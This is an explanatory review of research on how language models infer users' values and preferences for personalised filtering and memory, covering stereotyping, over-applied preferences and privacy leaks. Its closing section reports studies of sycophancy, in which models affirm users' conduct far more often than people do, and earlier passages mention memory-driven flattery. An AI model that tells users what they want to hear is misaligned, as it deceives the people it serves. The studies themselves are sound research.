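How much the statements helped also depended on the subject. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to 73% on religion and from 66% to 78% on ethics, but did not improve it on economic questions or on happiness. Religious answers are probably easier to predict from one another, since someone who believes in heaven usually believes in God too.

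GPT-4o had more trouble inferring how strongly a person held their views. The figures in the table come from a version of the test that grouped similar answers. When the options distinguished "very" from "quite", GPT-4o scored 36% with 200 statements and 33% with none, while choosing the most common answer worldwide scored 49%. Strength matters for filtering because a user who mildly dislikes pictures of injured animals may still want to read the pig farm exposé, but a user who cannot bear them will not.

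Demographic details alone helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 statements did, although inferring someone's values from their group risks stereotyping them.

### Past moral decisions

Later work found a similar weakness in newer models tested on other kinds of evidence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used the decisions of 132 people who had each chosen 40 times which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependent children and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each person saw a different set of randomly generated pairs.

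A model read 20 of a person's choices and predicted the other 20 as if it were that person. The researchers also asked it for the same predictions without showing it the 20 choices. In one version of the task, people had to pick a patient, and in the other they could also choose to flip a coin.

For comparison, the researchers fitted two small statistical models, neither trained on any text, to each person's 20 choices. One was a decision tree that could apply at most four tests in a row, such as whether one patient drank less than the other. The other was a neural network, which learns how much weight to give each number in the patients' descriptions.

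| Predictor | Must choose: no examples | Must choose: 20 examples | Coin allowed: no examples | Coin allowed: 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 64% | 47% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 64% | 52% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 61% | 47% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 58% | 44% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 57% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% | 48% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 54% | 48% | 43% |
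| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 51% | 41% | 43% |
| Decision tree | – | 77% | – | 71% |
| Small neural network | – | 82% | – | 76% |

When people had to choose a patient, the examples did not improve the language models' predictions on average. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than two points, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got worse. The small statistical models predicted well from the same 20 choices, so the choices contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

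Much of that information concerned people in general. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on a pooled set of 30 choices from each of the 132 people. The training examples described the patients but not the person choosing, so a model could learn only what people usually decide. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on the remaining choices still rose from 58% to 77%, higher than that of any prompted model given 20 of the individual's own decisions. A small neural network fitted to everyone's choices also reached 77%, compared with 82% for the networks fitted to one person each. Fitting to the individual may therefore add about five points, although the two experiments split the choices differently.

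Some models may also apply their priorities too rigidly to imitate a person. In a related experiment with 289 people, respondents usually favoured younger patients but would sometimes choose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of the other details. Like the respondents' preference for younger patients, a user's objection to cruelty may give way to other concerns, such as a hunter's need to feed a family.

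The task suited the small statistical models because three numbers described each patient. A decision tree cannot read a caption or recognise gloating, but a filter could use a language model to describe each post and a small statistical model to learn how the user responds to those descriptions. Epstein and colleagues similarly used random forests to adjust GPT-4o's value ratings for each reader.

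### Past comments

In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) studied the eight most active commenters on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Their comments contain reasons as well as verdicts, with between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts from each person. The task was to predict whether a commenter would find the behaviour in a new post acceptable.

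SOLAR is a system that predicts a commenter's verdict on a new conflict by finding similar conflicts they have judged before. For a post whose writer asked a girlfriend to stay out of the apartment during a poker night, a model lists the values in conflict, such as the partner's emotional needs and the writer's freedom. It does the same for the commenter's earlier comments and notes which value the commenter favoured each time. The system sorts these values into 111 broader groups and retrieves the five past comments with the most similar conflicts, which may be about other topics, such as weddings or money. GPT-4o then predicts the verdict from those comments.

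The researchers compared this method with simpler ways of choosing the five comments. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

| Comments shown to GPT-4o | All posts | Divisive posts | Two lenient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's, chosen at random | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| The user's own, chosen at random | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| The user's own, on similar posts | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
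| As above, including an opposite verdict | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| SOLAR | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o scored 0.72 when given comments by random other people, so most of SOLAR's 0.78 comes from judging posts as people in general would. Personal information should matter most on divisive posts, where fewer than 70% of commenters agreed. SOLAR's advantage was larger on those posts, but its score fell to 0.61. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for each user, scored 0.60. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of these threads, since they date from 2014 to 2023.

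The last column covers two users who condemned the writer less than 8% of the time. They make a hard test because a program can be right about them 92% of the time by always answering "acceptable". Macro F1 exposes this shortcut:

- F1 for "acceptable" = 2 × 0.92 × 1 / (0.92 + 1) ≈ 0.96
- F1 for "unacceptable" = 0, because the program never gives that answer
- Macro F1 = (0.96 + 0) / 2 = 0.48

FLAN-T5, one of the fine-tuned models, scored 0.48 on these two users, the same as if it had learned only that they rarely condemn anyone. To do better, a model has to recognise the few situations in which they do condemn someone, and the two users provided only 269 examples of these in total. The same difficulty arises when filtering posts for someone who hides only a few a month. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.65 to 0.73 when it was given the users' own comments, even randomly chosen ones. It did best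 when the examples included an exception to the user's usual verdict.

SOLAR can also summarise how a user tends to resolve a conflict. One commenter put respect for personal boundaries above social expectations 90% of the time, and another did so 45% of the time. A user could check and correct such a summary, although Lee and Goldwasser did not ask the eight commenters whether theirs were accurate. Replacing SOLAR's own 111 groups with the ten broader Schwartz values lowered its score to 0.76, slightly below the score for simply retrieving comments on similar posts.

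### Ordinary activity

Few people publish two thousand moral verdicts, but most social media users leave a long record of what they watched, liked and skipped. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 200 such records, each covering 30 days, with an average of more than 4,000 events per record. Only about 5% of the events were explicit signals such as likes, while almost 64% were skips.

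A skip is weak evidence of a user's preferences, because someone who scrolls past a pig farm exposé may find it upsetting, have already read it or have been interrupted. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 suggest several possible preferences behind each event and kept only those with repeated support. An explicit action, such as a like, counted for one point, and an implicit one, such as a long look at a post, counted for half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, which meant 20 likes or 100 long looks. Isolated skips were ignored, but many similar skips close together could establish a dislike.

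GPT-5.5 then inferred motives that might explain the preferences, such as a private worry or an unmet need, and wrote posts, messages and chatbot conversations to fill out each user's history. The researchers tested eight combinations of a model and a method of consulting the history. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 working as an agent, scored 53.7% across all the tasks.

In the ranking tasks, a model put posts in order for a user. The score, called NDCG@5, rewards placing the right post near the top. If there is one right post and the model puts it in position *r*, then

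score = 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r is 5 or less, and 0 otherwise

A right post in first place therefore scores 100%, in second place 63%, and in sixth place nothing. These are the ranges across the eight combinations:

| What the ranking had to reflect | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's stated request for more or less of a topic | 73–78% |
| Which post the user would engage with next | 25–35% |
| A hidden motive behind the user's activity | 6–24% |

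In the middle task, the model ranked 16 posts, one of which was the target. A random order would score about 18% on average, so the models did only slightly better than chance. Because the tasks used different material, the gap between the first and last rows is only a rough measure of how much harder it is to infer a preference than to follow a stated one. Still, it suggests that a filter should use a direct instruction when it can get one, rather than guess the user's motives.

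Reading more of the history did not always help. GPT-5.5 scored 13% on hidden motives when it read the whole history and 24% when a memory system selected a few relevant entries for it. Models also did better when the motive only had to shape a chatbot's reply, which a judging model scored at 42–66%.

The hidden motives are GPT-5.5's inferences, so a low score may mean only that another model interpreted the same activity differently. No real user could confirm which interpretation is right, because each artificial user combines the activity of about ten people with similar interests. The prediction of the next post has a firmer basis in behaviour, but people can engage with a post without approving of it. For example, someone might watch a gloating hunter's video to the end out of anger. *PersonaMem-v3* also deals mainly with interests, which are probably easier to infer from clicks than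 moral objections are.

### Chats

A chat can reveal more than a click because people explain themselves. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions described a friendly conversation and did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days. They then completed a standard 57-item questionnaire on the 19 Schwartz values, and a model predicted their answers from their chats.

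The predictions matched the participants' own value scores moderately well, but the model tended to overestimate self-direction, meaning independent thought and action, and to underestimate tradition. A model that missed a user's attachment to family customs might wrongly hide the hunting photograph. The subjects of the chats may explain part of the error. Only 6% of the topics the model extracted concerned culture, and a person can care about tradition without mentioning it to a chatbot. One participant pointed out that someone who talks mostly about work gives an impression based only on work.

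Participants also compared two charts of their values, one based on their questionnaire answers and one that the model based on their chats, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. The questionnaire records how people describe themselves, so in the other five cases the model's chart may have captured something the person had missed, or the person may have found it more flattering.

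In another test, a model answered questions as each participant would. Participants rated each answer from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), without knowing what information it was based on. Two questions were the same for everyone, and participants wrote the others themselves.

| Information behind the answers | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Participant's own questions |
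|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Nothing about the participant | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

A month of casual chat was therefore about as useful as a validated questionnaire for this purpose, though with 20 people the small differences in the top two rows mean little. The chats may have an advantage partly because a model that has read someone's messages can imitate how they write. The ratings in the last row are surprisingly high for the two shared questions, and a rating of nearly 5 is less impressive if an answer based on opposite values still seems half right.

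By the end, 13 of the participants believed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can sway such judgements even when the model is wrong. A model that infers a user's political views from chats could also start telling the user what they want to hear.

One person may need more than one profile. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a system that uses people's past conversations to build a separate value profile for each relationship, so that users can compare them. A user may joke with a brother about hunting but condemn it to a friend. A filter that averaged the two conversations would classify the user as indifferent, when the user may care a good deal and be avoiding an argument with the brother.

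### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask users about their preferences instead of inferring them, and the interviews that Popowski and colleagues tested improved many people's feeds. But questions take up the user's time, so an assistant that asked about every post would be useless. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much time it saves the user later.

Suppose the model thinks there is a probability *p* that the user objects to hunting photographs. Showing an unwanted photograph costs the user *S*, hiding a welcome one costs *H*, and answering a question costs *Q*. If the model expects *n* such photographs and the answer would settle all of them, it should ask when

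n × min(p × S, (1 − p) × H) > Q

The left side is the expected loss from making the better guess every time. In an invented example, *p* is 0.6, *S* is 3, *H* is 1 and *Q* is 2. Showing a photograph has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and hiding it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so hiding is the better guess. For one photograph, the model should not ask, because 0.4 is less than 2. For ten, the expected loss from hiding them is 4, so the model should ask. If the estimated probability of an objection were 0.95, hiding all ten would have an expected loss of only 0.5, and the model should hide them without asking.

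An agent has more reason to ask about a user's preferences than a filter does, since a purchase may be hard to undo. Someone who would answer yes to "Do you object to hunting?" might still want to see a cousin's hunting photograph, so an assistant might do better to show two or three real posts and ask which ones to hide. Some users will not have formed a view until they see the examples, as the YouTube creator found while labelling comments.

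This reasoning works only if the model can detect its own uncertainty. In the kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues gave models a third option besides the two patients. Models rarely chose it, whether it was worded as a coin flip or as "I need more information". Fine-tuning on people's decisions made them choose the coin flip more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

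A preference can also be unclear because what the user has said does not settle the case. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice this. They used abstract rankings, so that logic alone determines whether a question has an answer. The same problem can arise with a user's objections:

| What the user has said | Question | Answer |
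|---|---|---|
| Hunting photographs are worse than cruel jokes, and cruel jokes are worse than farm exposés | Are hunting photographs worse than farm exposés? | Yes |
| Hunting photographs are worse than cruel jokes, and hunting photographs are worse than farm exposés | Are cruel jokes worse than farm exposés? | Unknown |

The study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B. All were much less accurate when the right response was that the answer could not be determined, and in several settings their accuracy was close to zero. They did best when an item was plainly missing from a list and worst on comparisons like the one in the second row, where nothing looks missing and the model has to work out that no conclusion follows.

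The models often assumed preferences that the user had not stated. In one task, they were given a person's ranking of single items and had to predict which of two sets the person would prefer. Such a ranking does not show, for example, whether the person would prefer the first and fourth choices together or the second and third. All four models nearly always picked the set with the top item, even when that set had one item and the other had 20. Their answers seldom mentioned the assumption. A filter that made the same assumption might fill a feed with one excellent post and many bad ones.

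On some tasks, the models recognised more of the unanswerable questions when the options included "there is not enough information to decide". On one task, this option improved Gemini's detection of unanswerable questions, but Claude chose it even when the stated preferences settled the answer. An assistant with a similar bias would keep asking users about things they had already made clear.

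## Where models generalise too far from a group or a preference

A model has to generalise to predict a user's preferences in new cases, and it can generalise too far. It might predict that a conservative user approves of hunting because many conservatives do. It might also leave slaughterhouses out of a reading list on the history of farming because the user once asked for a feed without cruelty to animals. Evidence about the individual can correct the first mistake, but judging how far a preference extends requires some indication of why the user holds it.

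### From a group to a person

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how heavily models rely on group membership. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey. Four models received the profiles of real respondents and predicted their answers. An American profile listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party.

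One question asks whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after the family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's real answers, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. This share is

variation explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

In an invented example, four people from a town and four from the countryside rate from 1 to 5 how cruel they find a hunting photograph, and a model predicts their ratings.

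| | Town | Countryside | Between groups | Within groups | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 10 | 2/12 = 17% |
| Model's predictions | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 50% |

The real ratings average 3.5 in the town, 2.5 in the countryside and 3 overall. Each group's average is therefore 0.5 from the overall average, and adding up the square of this distance for all eight people gives 8 × 0.5² = 2. The squared distances between people's ratings and their own group's average add up to 10. The model gets both group averages right, but it leaves out most of the disagreement within each group, which makes where people live appear three times as important as it does in the real ratings.

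The models in the study also exaggerated the differences between groups. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation on this question, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the American questions, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times its real size.

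These examples are extreme. The researchers calculated how much of the variation each grouping explained only for the three American questions whose answers run along a scale. Across those questions and groupings, the models overstated this share by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Sample size may explain part of the excess, because the models answered for only about 100 people per question, while the real figures came from the full survey. With 100 people in seven categories, chance alone would make the categories appear to explain about 6% of the variation. That is far too little to account for the results on gender roles or banks.

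Asking a model for a single best guess also exaggerates the importance of groups. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement, so that politics explains only 1% of the variation. The best guess is that every conservative agrees and every liberal disagrees, and in those guesses politics explains all of the variation. The exaggeration persisted when the models gave a probability for each answer, so asking for a single guess is probably not the only cause. But a filter has to show or hide each post. If it knows only a user's politics, it will treat all conservatives alike, even if its estimates for the group are perfect.

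An older worry was that models remove the differences between groups. This is likely when a model knows nothing about its users and gives everyone the same typical answer, as the models Russo and colleagues tested often did. Models are more likely to exaggerate those differences when they have a group label and the question is one that people associate with that group. In both cases, a user who disagrees with most of their group gets the wrong answer. Sonnet, the more capable model, exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

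Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, found a similar effect in moral choices. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a driverless car should spare. The researchers gave three models 10,000 such dilemmas and told them to answer as, for example, a conservative or a progressive person. For each of nine features, such as age or social status, they calculated how much the feature changed the chance of being spared, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then measured the distance between two opposing personas:

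distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

Here *a* and *b* are the two personas' values for each feature. Real conservatives and progressives made similar choices, and age and gender divided people more than politics did. For GPT-4o, politics produced by far the largest distance, 0.48. Its conservative persona favoured people of high social status, while its progressive persona favoured those of low status. No real group in the comparison reversed its preference on any of the nine features.

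The political label also made GPT-4o worse at matching the choices of the people the label described. Without a persona, its choices were a distance of 0.85 from those of people overall, but with a progressive persona they were 1.16 from those of real progressives. The models are old, and telling a model to play a progressive person without giving other details encourages caricature. But an assistant that knows only a user's politics has about as little information.

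### Clues about who the user is

Most users never tell an assistant which groups they belong to, but their names and past chats provide clues. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested how such clues change seven models' answers. They conveyed a user's gender, ethnicity or age through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, and asked 1,666 questions. The questions included 500 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

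The researchers tested 24 combinations of a task and a characteristic for differences between groups. They found significant differences in 20 when the user's message stated the characteristic, in nine when the model was given an earlier conversation written by a real person, and in only one when the model's background instructions included a name. The most sensitive task was the moral posts, where adding any clue lowered the models' agreement with the forum's verdicts by up to seven percentage points.

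With more than ten million answers, even small differences are statistically significant, so the counts are a poor guide to how much a user would notice. The reversal in their direction is more troubling. Earlier conversations often led to lower scores for White users and higher scores for Black users, but on the moral posts, stating the user's ethnicity had the opposite effect. A company that tested its assistant only by stating users' ethnicity could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how it treats people in ordinary use.

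A model can also infer a user's group from their interests. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked three small models for advice on foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypically linked to a group. They used probes on the models' activations to detect assumptions about the user. After conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, the probes indicated that Gemma 2 9B treated the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations.

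The models almost never revealed these assumptions when users asked directly about their own race or gender, but the assumptions could appear in other answers. When one simulated user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a story about a festival from "my culture", the story included Korean street food and K-pop. That request calls for a guess, so the story is weaker evidence of a problem than the cases where users had already stated who they were. A model might treat a user as a woman because he discussed stereotypically female hobbies, even after he had said he was a man. For some combinations of gender and interests, the probe showed Llama assigning the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

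The researchers could largely correct this by adding the direction for the stated group to the model's activations. They had less success with users who had not stated a group. Pushing the model towards "no information" often made its answers mention the stereotyped group more. The same problem could arise with hunting photographs. If a user chats about tractors and church suppers, the model may assume that the user tolerates such photographs, even though the user has never said so and has had no occasion to correct the assumption.

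### Preferences that spread to other tasks

Many assistants keep a memory, a stored list of facts and preferences that the model receives with each new request. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ignore remembered preferences that don't suit the task. They created ten user profiles, each with about 152 entries, including five preferences such as a humorous tone or bold formatting. The models wrote messages for the users in 39 formal situations, such as applying to a bank for a loan. Three annotators decided whether each preference suited each message, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

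The test measures two rates. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model used, which corresponds to a filter's false positive rate. The appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that it used, which corresponds to recall. The researchers ran the test with an ordinary memory prompt and again with an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task.

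| Model | Misapplied: ordinary prompt | Misapplied: with instruction | Rightly applied: ordinary prompt | Rightly applied: with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini used unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. One model's letter to a tenant screening company compared the user's rental history to a salad bar at a doughnut convention. Mistral 7B, a small model, had the lowest misapplication rate in the study, at 38%, but it used only half of the suitable preferences and so seems to have ignored preferences in general.

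Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that apply everywhere, and that prompting does not fully solve the problem. But the instruction to be selective removed most of Gemini's and Claude's errors with little downside, so these models could usually tell which preferences were unsuitable but did not use that ability by default. Letting a model reason in writing made it use more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. When the prompt also asked for selectivity, reasoning reduced misapplication in the one model for which the researchers report this combination.

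*BenchPreS* deals with style, and moral preferences usually apply in more contexts than stylistic ones. Someone who wants emojis in casual chats does not want them in a letter to a bank. A person's view that hunting is cruel doesn't change when they write to a bank, but most such letters should not mention it.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested models on everyday requests with the RPEval benchmark. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. The task was to judge whether the remembered preference should determine the answer, add to a more general answer or play no part. When the preference should have played no part, people answered correctly 86% of the time and models 6% to 38% of the time. Random choice would score 33%.

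| | Correctly ignored an irrelevant preference |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% |

Four models are too few to support Feng and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst of all. The prompts in this test already told the models to consider whether a preference was relevant. The instruction in *BenchPreS* may have worked better because a joke in a loan application is an obvious mistake, while the everyday requests in Feng and colleagues' test called for finer judgement.

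Newer models still make these errors. *PersonaMem-v3*, which Jiang and colleagues built from records of social media activity, includes tasks in which the right response is to leave personal information out. When given the user's whole history, GPT-5.5 scored 75% on these tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 38%. Gemini revealed private information in 37% of its answers.

### Why it happens and what reduces it

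The proposed explanation is that models tend to reuse whatever is in their context, the text they receive with a request. A model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and words already in the context become more likely. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, Feng and colleagues observed that words from an unrelated preference, such as "lively" and "reunion", became more likely and pushed the answer towards a party theme.

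*OP-Bench* (2026) found that models paid more attention to remembered entries than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and a high weight does not prove that an entry changed the answer. *OP-Bench* also found that memory systems supplied many entries even when they were irrelevant to the question. Yoon and colleagues suggest that training also contributes, because it rewards models for following preferences but seldom for leaving them out.

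One remedy is to give the model fewer memories. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried a filter that passed on only the memories most similar in meaning to the question. They measured leakage, which occurs when a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another part.

| How the model received the memories | Leakage | Failed to use a helpful memory |
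|---|---|---|
| One plain list | 56% | 23% |
| Only those similar to the question | 24% | 71% |
| Grouped under headings such as health or work | 47% | 21% |

The similarity filter more than halved leakage, but the models then failed to use most of the helpful memories. Similarity is a poor guide to relevance, since a request for sleep music resembles an irrelevant preference for rhythmic music, while a request for interview shoes may not look much like a relevant note about animal welfare. Grouping the memories under headings, with new headings where needed, reduced leakage less but preserved useful personalisation. It made almost no difference to flattery caused by memories.

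Summarising the user's history has mixed results. In the *PersonaMem-v3* tasks, a summary raised Gemini's score from 38% to 63% and cut its privacy leaks from 37% to 6.5%, but it lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75% to 71%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treated everything in the summary as safe to use.

Feng and colleagues instead had the model work out what the user probably meant. Their method, RP-Reasoner, starts from the idea that people choose their words to suit what they want:

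P(intention | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intention, memory) × P(intention | memory)

Suppose a model remembers that a user avoids leather, and the user asks for "a good history of shoemaking". The user might want any good history, or one that leaves out leather. In this invented example, the probabilities based on the memory alone are 0.7 and 0.3. Someone who wanted any good history would use those words with probability 0.6, while someone who wanted leather left out would almost certainly say so, and would make the bare request with a probability of only 0.05.

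- Any good history: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- A history without leather: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015
- Probability that the user wants leather left out: 0.015 / (0.42 + 0.015) ≈ 3%

The assistant should therefore ignore the user's preference about leather. If the user asked for interview shoes, the preference could apply, because the user might expect the assistant to remember it without being told again. RP-Reasoner has the model rank the possible intentions on each of the two factors and then adds the ranks, rather than calculating exact probabilities.

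On requests with several remembered preferences, RP-Reasoner raised the share of preferences that a model handled correctly from 40% to 52%. The researchers also tested it on failures from a commercial assistant and report that it fixed about 80% of them. In the detailed results, the model handled 83% of the preferences correctly with RP-Reasoner and 55% with a plain prompt, so the method accounts for only part of that success. When simply reminded to judge relevance, the model handled only 24% correctly.

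### Learning from users when to use a memory

All these tests depend on researchers' judgements of when a memory belongs in an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) relied instead on 87 users, who compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, one with the person's memories and one without. The prompts varied in how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories.

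| Instruction for using memories | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they clearly help | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Wherever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The researchers chose pairs in which the memories had changed the answer substantially, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. In these pairs, using more personal information made the answers less popular, but automatic judges did not detect this. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time. A reward model, which scores answers and can guide another model's training, rated that answer higher 81% of the time when also given the memories. An assistant trained on such scores would probably learn to bring up personal details more often than its users want.

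The researchers then learned a scoring rule from the 291 clear preferences. A model compared the two answers in each pair on about a dozen features, and a simple statistical model gave each feature a weight:

P(user prefers the answer with memories) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here *x* is the difference between the answers on a feature, *w* is the feature's weight and *b* is a constant. Answers with memories did better when the memories were relevant to the question and the evidence justified any assumptions about the user, and worse when the answers included assumptions that the question didn't warrant.

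The rule predicted the choices of people outside its training data with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for a model asked to judge directly and 55% for always choosing the answer without memories. That is close to the limit, since people who repeated the task after three days confirmed their own strong preferences only 74% of the time. The rule's two largest weights were for headings and length, which have nothing to do with memory, and the three memory features alone reached 62.5% accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that an assistant trained with this rule uses memories better.

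### When a preference should reach further

An assistant that became too cautious about generalising would make the opposite error and treat every preference as an isolated request. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models extend a preference to new cases that share its reason. In its example, a user who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want natural, eco-friendly cleaning products. The test used 100 artificial users, each with ten preferences that emerged from conversations and three more that the models had to infer from those ten.

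All seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse on the inferred preferences than on the original ones. A sentence reminding them to consider the user's past preferences improved their scores on the inferred preferences. With the reminder, five models did better on these than they had on the original preferences without it. Those five could evidently make some of the inferences but did not attempt them unprompted. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved less.

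A model graded the answers, partly on whether they mentioned the user's preference. An assistant could therefore lose marks for recommending a suitable product without mentioning the preference, and gain marks for bringing up the user's habits, which real users often disliked. The test also relied on the researchers' view of which preferences follow from which. For example, a user may buy cruelty-free cosmetics only because they object to animal testing, and have no interest in natural ingredients. Recommending natural cleaning products to that user would be over-generalising, but checking whether cleaning products had been tested on animals would be reasonable.

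The right reach of a preference depends on the reason for it. An assistant may know that a user avoids leather, but the same habit has different consequences for different people:

| Why the user avoids leather | A wool jumper | A second-hand leather bag | Plastic imitation leather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing animals for clothing is wrong | Perhaps acceptable | Depends on the user | Acceptable |
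| Cattle farming and tanning harm the environment | Perhaps not | Probably acceptable | Perhaps not |
| The user's religion protects cows | Acceptable | Not acceptable if it is cowhide | Acceptable |
| Tanning chemicals irritate the user's skin | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

An assistant that stored only "avoids leather" might wrongly reject wool for the user with sensitive skin, or wrongly recommend plastic to the user who worries about pollution. The user's reason for avoiding leather also matters when they are shopping for someone else. A user with sensitive skin can buy leather boots for a brother, but a user who objects to killing animals may not want to buy them for anyone.

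An assistant that stored the reason along with the preference would avoid many of these mistakes, and one that does not know the reason can ask for it before an expensive purchase. Knowing the reason would not settle every case. Two people who both object to killing animals for clothing can disagree about a second-hand leather bag, because one thinks that buying it harms no animal and the other does not want to wear an animal's skin.

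## When the model agrees with the user instead of judging

An assistant that knows why a user avoids leather can choose boots by the user's standards, and agreeing with the user is part of that task. Other requests require the assistant to judge the user's own conduct. Suppose the user who objects to cruelty to animals sees a brother's hunting photograph, calls him a murderer in front of his children, and asks an assistant whether that was wrong. The user's values determine whether the photograph belongs in the user's feed, but not whether the brother deserved the insult. A reply is sycophantic if it says the user did nothing wrong only because the user is the one asking.

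A reply that clears the user does not show why the model cleared them. The model may clear anyone who did the same thing, the user may have given a good reason, or the model may agree with whoever is asking. Researchers can separate these possibilities in three ways. They can give the model each person's account of the same conflict and check whether it clears both. They can present the same text as the user's own story or as a stranger's. They can also compare how far the user's opinion moves the model's judgement with how far the evidence should move it.

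### How often models take the user's side

The best-known figures come from a simpler comparison of models with people, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, then used another model to check whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

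| Prompts | Number | Models affirmed the user | People affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for everyday advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | – |

The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did, meaning 49 percentage points. In its chart for everyday advice, people affirmed users 39% of the time and models averaged 48 points higher, which is more than twice the human rate. A 49% increase on 39% would give only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the chart in percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above people. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists.

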